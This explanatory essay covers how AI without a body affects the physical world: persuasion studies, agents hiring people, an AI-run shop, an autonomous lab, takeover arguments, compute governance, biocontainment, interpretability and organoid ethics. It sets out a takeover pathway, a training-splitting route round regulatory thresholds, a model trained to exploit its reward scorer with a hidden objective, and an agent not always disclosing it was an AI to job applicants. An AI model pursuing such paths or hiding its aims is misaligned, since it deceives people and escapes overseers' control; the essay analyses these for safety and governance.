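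An AI without a body can move matter by sending signals to something that responds to them. A few taps on a screen can make a phone buzz on the other side of the world (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025), and an online order can put a van on the road. How much a program can do this way depends on what receives its signals and how reliably it responds.

### Plan, channel and use

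A system needs three things to carry out a physical action. It has to be able to plan the action. It needs a channel, meaning anything that turns its signals into movement, such as a motor, a paid worker or a laboratory machine. And it has to use the channel, either because somebody tells it to or because its training has left it inclined to. In terms of probabilities:

P(action) = P(plan) × P(channel, given the plan) × P(use, given both)

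If the three factors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the action has a 4% chance of happening. Guaranteeing the channel raises this only to 8%, because the AI is still unlikely to use it. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the factors precisely. The second factor also depends on the first, because a better planner can find more channels, for example by earning money and hiring someone.

An AI's substrate and body mainly affect the channel through which it acts. They can affect the other factors too. A network of DNA strands is far too slow to plan much, and a robot built to protect its own existence might be inclined to do things that a chatbot would not.

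| System | Planning | Channel | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model with internet access | Strong on many tasks | People, shops, laboratories and connected machines, within its budget and permissions | Depends on instructions and training |
| Robot in a locked room | As good as the model that controls it | Its own arms, as far as the walls | Depends on instructions and training |
| Neuron culture in an incubator | Almost none | Electrodes, and whatever the software connects to them | Cells respond to stimulation but cannot follow instructions |

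The robot is the only one of the three with a body, yet it can affect far less of the world than the cloud model can. An internet connection would give the robot the cloud model's channels too. Connecting the neuron culture to a robot arm would let the cells move objects, but they would still have no plan for doing so.

### Persuading people

The most versatile way for an AI without a body to act on the physical world is through people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations, that tested how well AI can change what people think and do. Most of the researchers were at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

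In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare, and competed for a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

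Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

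The fourth experiment measured behaviour, comparing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, each of 2,888 participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, about three times the canvassers' effect.

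Giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than delivering a parcel, and easier still than doing something risky for a stranger. The AI systems' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months later. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But someone running a single errand only has to stay persuaded until it is done.

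Reaching people may be harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messaging services check who is using them, and that few people outside a paid study would discuss policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in the first experiment.

### Paying people

An AI with money may not need to be unusually persuasive to get people to act for it, since it can pay them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in 2026, advertises itself as a place where AI agents can hire people. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, nearly all from this site. Of these tasks, 48.5% involved physical action and 37.1% asked for a photograph as proof. A photograph lets an AI without a body check the result and decide what to ask for next.

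Most of the customers were apparently human. The customer was labelled an agent or bot in 72 listings, posted under 20 displayed names, and labelled human in 676. These labels depend on what users or the site report, so they could be wrong in either direction. More than half of all the listings had already been cancelled, and a listing doesn't prove that anyone did the work. AI agents can use the site to advertise work, but the listings don't establish that they use it much.

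Better evidence comes from a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive, deciding what to sell and at what price. Luna also commissioned a mural, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes, and did not always mention it was an AI unless they asked. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers to run the shop floor.

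So an AI without a body can fill a room with goods and staff, but Luna needed people's help to do it. Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay. The company also had to intervene when one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. After the company told it to search its memory for its own rules, Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

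Luna's worst mistakes were mostly in planning. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom. They arrived, so the purchasing channel worked, but Luna needed only one and put the other 999 on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of another agent, which ordered 120 eggs for the company's Stockholm café although the kitchen had no stove. The agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

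Some of the failures happened because the human staff had so little authority. When two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, the employee in the shop wasn't allowed to take their money. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

### Laboratories that run a model's experiments

A model can also direct machines that somebody else has built. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston and gave it the task of making protein more cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a cycle that they ran six times:

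1. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures for plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times each, along with controls.
2. A program rejected any design that the laboratory's machines could not carry out.
3. Robotic arms and a track moved the plates between instruments that dispensed the liquids, kept them warm and measured the protein.
4. The measurements went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notes and designed the next batch.

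The best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates over six months, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 on 580 plates. By either count, the model chose far more experiments than a person could carry out by hand in that time.

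People still prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. When the first results varied too much, they changed some of the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately. Halfway through, they improved the cell extract, switched to a different DNA template, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous record. Costs fell sharply in the next round, so the drop cannot be attributed to the model alone. The record figure comes from tests in small tubes, which staff handled manually.

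This channel was also narrow by design. GPT-5 could combine only the ingredients on a list, in amounts the machines could dispense. It suggested additions to the list, and staff bought those that were commercially available.

Connected infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, would be a much more dangerous channel. AI agents have broken into other organisations' computer systems, as in the July 2026 attack by coordinated agents, but breaking into a system is not the same as controlling the machinery it may run.

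### Yudkowsky and Soares on biology and nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, think that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, would need only online access to begin with. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement argue roughly as follows:

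1. A superintelligence with online access could obtain money and help from people.
2. It could use them, and later machines under its control, to carry out physical work and experiments.
3. It would learn from these experiments much faster than human scientists do, and could design microscopic machines that make copies of themselves and build other things.
4. It would then no longer depend on people, who would be unable to stop it.

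For the first step, they cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. It asked for money to rent a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its audience, according to AI Frontiers. This shows that people will give money to a program, but not that the program could spend it well. Luna also had a budget, and its shop has not yet made a profit.

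Their main evidence for the third step comes from biology. Algae are a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight, and can double in number in less than a day. Given the right genetic instructions, the ribosomes in their cells can build a vast range of proteins. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's supplement, explains that evolution can only make small changes to existing designs, and that each change has to be useful immediately. Evolution has therefore relied on proteins, whose folded shapes depend on forces much weaker than the bonds in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that living things are far from the limits of what is possible, and that a good enough designer could do much better.

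This is a strong argument that self-copying microscopic machines can exist, since algae do, but a weaker argument that anyone could soon design a new kind that does what its designer wants. The supplement acknowledges that something can be physically possible without engineers being able to do it. It praises the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that every book ever written could fit into a speck of dust. Feynman was right about the direction of progress, but his calculation did not show how long it would take. More than sixty years later, a tiny memory card holds about a fifty-seventh as much in a larger space.

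Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that hardly anyone has tried to work out such a timetable for very capable AI. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they can use, and then estimating how long the work would take. Without such estimates, forecasts of nanotechnology within a year or two of superintelligence rest mostly on assumptions about how clever the AI would be. In an older page, Open Philanthropy found little consensus that atomically precise manufacturing was even feasible. A review in Lawfare also treats it as an open question whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

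### Slow experiments and missing supplies

A common reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that faster thinking does not make cells grow faster or experiments finish sooner. They accept that a superintelligence would sometimes have to wait for results, but they think it could shorten the wait by running many tests in parallel, inventing quicker ones, or finding the answer in existing data. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, gives the example of Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists waited until 1919 to test it on starlight during an eclipse, although the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not.

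Einstein had good measurements of Mercury that astronomers had already made, but many of the measurements needed for a new kind of biological machine may not exist. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the cheapest mixture yielded about ten times as much protein per litre in a small tube as in a well on a plate, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid in the well. Even a brilliant chemist might have struggled to predict the size of that difference without testing both containers.

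The same project also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because most of its time was not spent on the chemistry. Each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours, so six rounds would have taken only five days if all the plates in a round could run at once, but the project took six months. More machines and better planning could have saved much of the difference, although staff would still have had to fetch ingredients and fix problems.

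Supplies are another constraint. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have cut costs further, but staff could not buy most of them. A more capable system could have designed a way to make them, but that would have required other materials and more experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares focus on biology partly because cells avoid this problem once they exist. Algae, for example, need little more than light, water, air and a few minerals. But an ordinary laboratory, relying on ordinary deliveries, would still have to build the first working version of an artificial machine.

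### A trial of practical skill

Laboratory work also relies on tacit skill, practical knowledge that is hard to put into words. If written advice from an AI could replace that skill, an AI could do much more through an unskilled helper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work needed to make a virus. Staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

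Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This one-person difference is not evidence that AI made participants worse, and it does not rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

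Other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

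Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. The models also made mistakes that beginners could not spot, and 40% of the AI group never sent a model a picture of their work. The models ran without safety classifiers, which screen out dangerous answers, so such screening cannot explain the result.

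The trial ran from June to August 2025, and GPT-5 was released only in its final weeks. It shows that the models of that time did not produce large gains for beginners, despite scoring high on written biology tests. It cannot show how much a later model would help, particularly one that watched through a camera and corrected each movement as it happened. Repeating the trial with current models and enough participants would be the most direct way to find out.

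The trial also did not test the kind of helpers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Its participants were beginners, and a system with money could hire someone who already had the skill or send its designs to an automated laboratory. But Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A system that started with only online access would have to find these itself, along with people or companies willing to do the work.

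## Stopping, inspecting and owing consideration to each kind of system

If a capable system did find people and companies willing to work for it, how hard it would be to stop would depend partly on what it runs on. Turning off the power stops a program in a data centre at once, but the operator may have backups and a thief may have taken a copy. If the developer published the weights, thousands of strangers also have copies. Stopping the program for good means deleting every copy or making sure that nobody with a copy has enough chips to run it.

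The difficulties are reversed for a neuron culture, which is easy to stop permanently but hard to pause. The cells die without warmth and nutrients, and nobody has a copy of what they have learned. Turning off the game ends the signals, but the cells keep firing and changing their connections, so an operator can't halt a culture for a week, investigate it and resume from the same point.

### Why governments would count chips

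Many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why this could work. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, while data and trained models are much harder to withhold because people can copy them. Officials can measure computing power, and only a few companies control key steps in making the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses these facts to propose a way of checking that countries are keeping to a treaty. If governments can locate nearly all AI chips and verify that they are being put to harmless uses, they can be confident that nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI.

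These reasons apply to today's digital machines, not to intelligence in general, and the same work acknowledges that AI developers could use other computing hardware. A warehouse of CL1 units would contain no AI chips, so a chip count would miss it, though its price and its need for thousands of new cultures a day would make it conspicuous. A chip count would also miss a block of glass with a model's weights built into it, but somebody would first have to train the model on ordinary chips.

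Spreading out digital chips is a more immediate way to weaken the system. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two cases that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates several sites, and a government can order that company to stop. In decentralised training, volunteers contribute machines and nobody is in charge. The machines would coordinate directly, and if some dropped out, the rest would reorganise and keep training. To stop them, officials would have to find and disconnect them one by one. No training system was fully decentralised in 2025, but Kryś and colleagues report that some developers were aiming for it.

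Spreading the work out can also hide its size. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. A developer could split a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs evenly among eight cloud companies, and each would see only 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". Cloud companies might notice which machines were exchanging data, but they would have to share information with one another. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves few clues.

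*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies two more weaknesses. Better algorithms may reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous system, and more countries may learn to make their own chips. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, goes further and calls AI computing "just distributed computing". According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he thinks governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is at best unrealistic.

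Mueller's objection is too strong for now, because a rule can constrain the largest projects without reaching every computer. Volunteers trained the large model Covenant-72B with about a twentieth of the computation set as the European threshold. Spreading training across many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and companies with huge data centres can use the same methods. But counting chips offers little protection against a system that needs few of them, and better algorithms may make such a system more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

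### Containing cells that multiply

A stolen model file needs machines that somebody else has built, but an escaped bacterium can make its own. Manufacturers therefore keep engineered microbes behind physical barriers such as sealed tanks. Biologists also build safeguards into the cells, mainly of two kinds:

- **Engineered dependence.** The cells need a substance that they can't make and are unlikely to find in nature. Biologists call this auxotrophy.
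- **Kill switches.** A gene circuit makes a poison unless a particular chemical is present. In a system from 1987, described in *Preparing synthetic biology for the world*, bacteria that lost their supplement made a protein that damaged their own membranes.

Researchers measure how well a safeguard works by removing the chemical and counting the cells that still grow:

escape frequency = surviving cells ÷ all living cells at the start

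The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggests a limit of 10⁻⁸, or one surviving cell in 100 million. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* applies this limit to a 100-millilitre flask with 100 million cells per millilitre. The flask holds 10 billion cells, so up to about 100 could survive. The table applies the same calculation to several safeguards.

| Safeguard | Escape frequency | Survivors among 10 billion cells |
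|---|---|---|
| NIH guideline | 10⁻⁸ | 100 |
| 18 strains that depend on theophylline, a drug | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 18,000 to 290,000 |
| Yeast kill switch with two triggers | below 10⁻⁹ for over six days | fewer than 10 |
| Several growth limits combined | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |

*A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* is the source of the theophylline figures, which may be too pessimistic because most were at the limit of what the test could detect. The yeast result comes from a review in *Reprogramming secretion systems in Klebsiella quasipneumoniae*, and the last row comes from Bisson (2025), *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*.

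Kill switches fail mainly because cells mutate. In *Secure biosystems design in Saccharomyces cerevisiae establishes effective biocontainment strategies*, Lamb and colleagues (2025) studied how yeast escapes a switch that makes a poison when the cells no longer have camphor. Bisson explains that some cells escaped through mutations in the switch itself and others through changes elsewhere in their DNA. Extra copies of the switch helped, but a mutation could break one copy, and the cell could then overwrite the working copies with the broken one. An industrial strain escaped more often than a laboratory strain. More escapes appear the longer an experiment lasts, so Lamb and colleagues question whether a single limit on escapes means much without a stated time period.

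Combining safeguards helps, though multiplying their failure rates may not accurately predict how much. If two safeguards each failed in one cell in 100,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one cell in 10 billion. But one mutation might disable both, and researchers often measure the two rates in different organisms under different conditions.

Laboratory tests are also a poor guide to survival outdoors. *Biocontainment of Genetically Engineered Algae* points out that escaped cells might find the missing chemical somewhere in nature. Bisson gives the example of UCD522, a wine yeast that fell out of favour because it can produce bad smells. It still lives in vineyards in several regions where wineries once used it. Bisson concludes that nobody may be able to guarantee zero escapes, and that this matters less if the engineered trait is harmless. Present gene circuits compute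 too little to be intelligent, so an escape would be an ecological problem.

### Reading weights and reading tissue

Before deciding whether to stop a system, its operators would want to know what it is trying to do. Anyone who has a digital model's file can read every weight exactly, but the weights are hard to interpret. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, which would take almost 90,000 years to read at one a second, and no single weight stands for an aim such as "please the user". Researchers instead look for patterns across many internal numbers, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with places and dates. They can also change a few of those numbers, run the model again from the same point and see what happens.

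In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether access to a model's weights helps investigators find a hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. Four teams are a small sample, and the training data may have helped more than the weights did. The researchers had also planted the aim, so the result doesn't show that investigators would find one that arose by accident.

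Investigators can measure far less in living tissue. DishBrain's equipment recorded from 1,024 electrodes at once, about one for every thousand cells. Even recording from all 26,000 electrodes on the array would leave about 38 cells per electrode. FinalSpark's organoids have only eight electrodes each. Electrodes also detect only firing. They do not directly measure the strengths of the connections between cells, which probably hold much of what a culture has learned.

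Researchers can map the connections between neurons by slicing tissue thinly and photographing it with an electron microscope, but this kills the cells. They have mapped an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, a seventh of the number of cells in a DishBrain culture. Even a complete map may not be enough to predict behaviour. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986 and still cannot fully predict what it will do.

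Behaviour is also easier to test in some systems than in others. A developer can put identical copies of a digital model through thousands of invented situations, although a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Each test changes a cell culture, and no two cultures are identical. Sequencing a DNA circuit reveals its design but not the concentrations that hold its current memory. The messages within a group of AI agents may be readable, but they may belong to many companies, and nobody may have them all. Digital models offer the best chance of checking a system's aims, but nobody can yet do so reliably even with them.

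### The case that consciousness needs living matter

A system has moral standing if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Most philosophers connect this with consciousness, and especially with the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On that view, if consciousness requires living matter, switching off a program on silicon does not wrong the program, though it may harm its users.

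John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program could be enough for a mind. His argument, together with his later writing on consciousness, goes roughly like this:

1. Running a program means handling symbols according to formal rules.
2. A person in a room could follow such rules and answer questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding, or for consciousness.
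4. Brains produce consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food.
5. Therefore a conscious machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain, beyond running the right program.

Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulation of a calculation does produce the answer, so the comparison only helps his case if consciousness is more like rain than like arithmetic. Critics also reply that the whole Chinese room might understand Chinese even if the person inside does not. Searle did not claim that only living cells could have the necessary powers, and left that question for scientists to answer.

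In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives a more specific reason to link consciousness to life. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and they do so partly by predicting and regulating the body's internal condition. Seth thinks that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from this regulation. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of living cells, so a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. He concludes that consciousness probably depends on being alive and that AI on its present course is unlikely to have it.

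Seth offers this view as plausible, not proven. Its weak point is the step from human consciousness to all consciousness. Even if people's feelings come from regulating a body, another kind of mind might have experiences that come from something else.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

David Chalmers defends the opposite view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He asks the reader to imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did.

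1. Each replacement preserves the brain's detailed organisation, so the person's behaviour never changes.
2. Suppose that the fully silicon brain is not conscious. Then consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.
3. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none, which is hard to believe.
4. If it faded, there would be a stage when the person saw only a dull pink but sincerely reported a bright red. A rational, attentive person would be completely wrong about their own experience.
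5. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious.

He adds a case in which a switch connects the person's brain either to some of its own neurons or to a silicon copy of them. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch might change the person's experience from red to blue, yet the person would notice nothing.

The main reply, which Seth also makes, is that the parts may be impossible. Neurons release chemicals, consume fuel, clear waste and change shape, all of which can affect when they fire. A part that matched a neuron in every relevant way might have to be alive. Chalmers can answer that the parts need to copy only what affects the rest of the brain, but nobody knows how much that includes. Another reply accepts the surgery but rejects step 5, because the mistake described in step 4 may not be so implausible. The person's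 reports come from the same organisation as before, so they would stay the same even if the experience had faded, which makes them poor evidence that it hadn't.

Neither view implies that a system must be conscious to be capable. If Searle and Seth are right, a program on silicon could do everything a definition of AGI requires and feel nothing. If Chalmers is right, a machine with the brain's detailed organisation would be conscious, but engineers can achieve high performance with a different organisation, as they did with chess programs that beat champions without copying their brains. Chalmers put the chance that the language models of 2023 were conscious below 10%.

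### What a neuron culture might be owed

A neuron culture can do little, but it is made of the material that Searle and Seth consider important. That removes one reason to doubt that it is conscious, but it doesn't show that the culture feels anything, since the human cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons and seems to contribute little to consciousness. Chalmers thinks the organisation matters, and a layer of cells on a chip isn't organised like a brain. Both sides can therefore doubt that present cultures are conscious, though Seth would worry about developments such as more lifelike tissue, and Chalmers about more brain-like wiring.

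*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) holds that present organoids lack consciousness and that human neurons alone do not confer moral status. The researchers' own organoids are less than half a millimetre wide and have fewer than 100,000 neurons. Thomas Hartung later told JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that experiments were still very far from producing anything relevant to ethicists. He must have meant consciousness, because his 2024 review treats donor consent as a current issue, and an ethicist attends all of his laboratory's meetings.

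Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, want precautions now. They start from the free energy principle, on which DishBrain's designers based their training. The neuroscientist Mark Solms and Karl Friston have proposed that a sufficiently complex system feels rising uncertainty as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant. If so, the random pulses after each miss would be unpleasant for a culture that complex. Milford and colleagues think DishBrain's million or so cells are probably too few for such feelings, but that later systems may have enough. Until researchers agree on how to detect consciousness, they propose limits on the number and types of neurons, on the uses, and on the length of experiments. They think a ban on all such research may be excessive.

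Their argument is weaker than it looks, because DishBrain's designers can use the free energy principle to explain learning without accepting Solms and Friston's theory of feeling. Khajehnejad and colleagues also ran a program based on Friston's ideas on an ordinary computer, and few people would worry that it suffered. But there are reasons for caution that don't depend on this theory. There is no agreed test for consciousness in tissue, and a mistake would be hard to correct because a culture can't be restored from a backup.

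Researchers disagree about how soon brain organoids might be owed moral consideration. Alysson Muotri of the University of California, San Diego, believes organoids may already be conscious in "their own way", according to Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026). Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, is not worried yet. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory, also at Stanford, has joined four organoids to reproduce the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain, but the bioethicist Alta Charo explains in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that this tissue still lacks the circuits needed to feel pain.

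### Donors and existing law

Consent is a problem whether or not organoids are conscious. Many laboratories use stem cells from people who gave broad permission for future research. These donors probably expected their cells to help study disease, not to become part of a commercial computer. Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* describes a proposal, published in *Nature*, that researchers ideally create new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing. If that isn't possible, they would ask earlier donors again, and if that isn't possible either, an independent committee would decide.

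Even a donor's explicit consent has limits. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, point out that if an organoid could suffer, the donor would be agreeing to let someone else be harmed. The law does not currently recognise organoids as third parties. It treats them as the property of researchers and their institutions, not of the donor.

Existing rules mainly govern how researchers obtain and handle the cells:

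- **Australia.** Kagan's team ran DishBrain under national codes for research on people and for the care and use of animals, with approval from their institutions.
- **United States.** Federal rules cover stem-cell research and animal research, and NIH guidelines restrict funding for some mixtures of human and animal cells.
- **United Kingdom.** General rules on medical research and human tissue apply, but the country has no specific regulation for brain organoids.
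- **Germany.** Traditions that give great weight to human dignity could impose stricter limits.

Animal-welfare rules protect a rat that receives a transplanted organoid, but they don't protect the organoid itself, whether it is in the rat or in a dish. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports that seventy scientists, ethicists and others met at Asilomar in California in November 2025 to discuss oversight. Greely, who helped organise the meeting, told Undark that most participants seemed to want somebody to watch over the field but did not agree on who or how. He imagines twenty carefully chosen organoids joined into something about the size of a mouse's brain. Regulators limit the pain that researchers may cause a mouse, but no regulator does this for the organoids.
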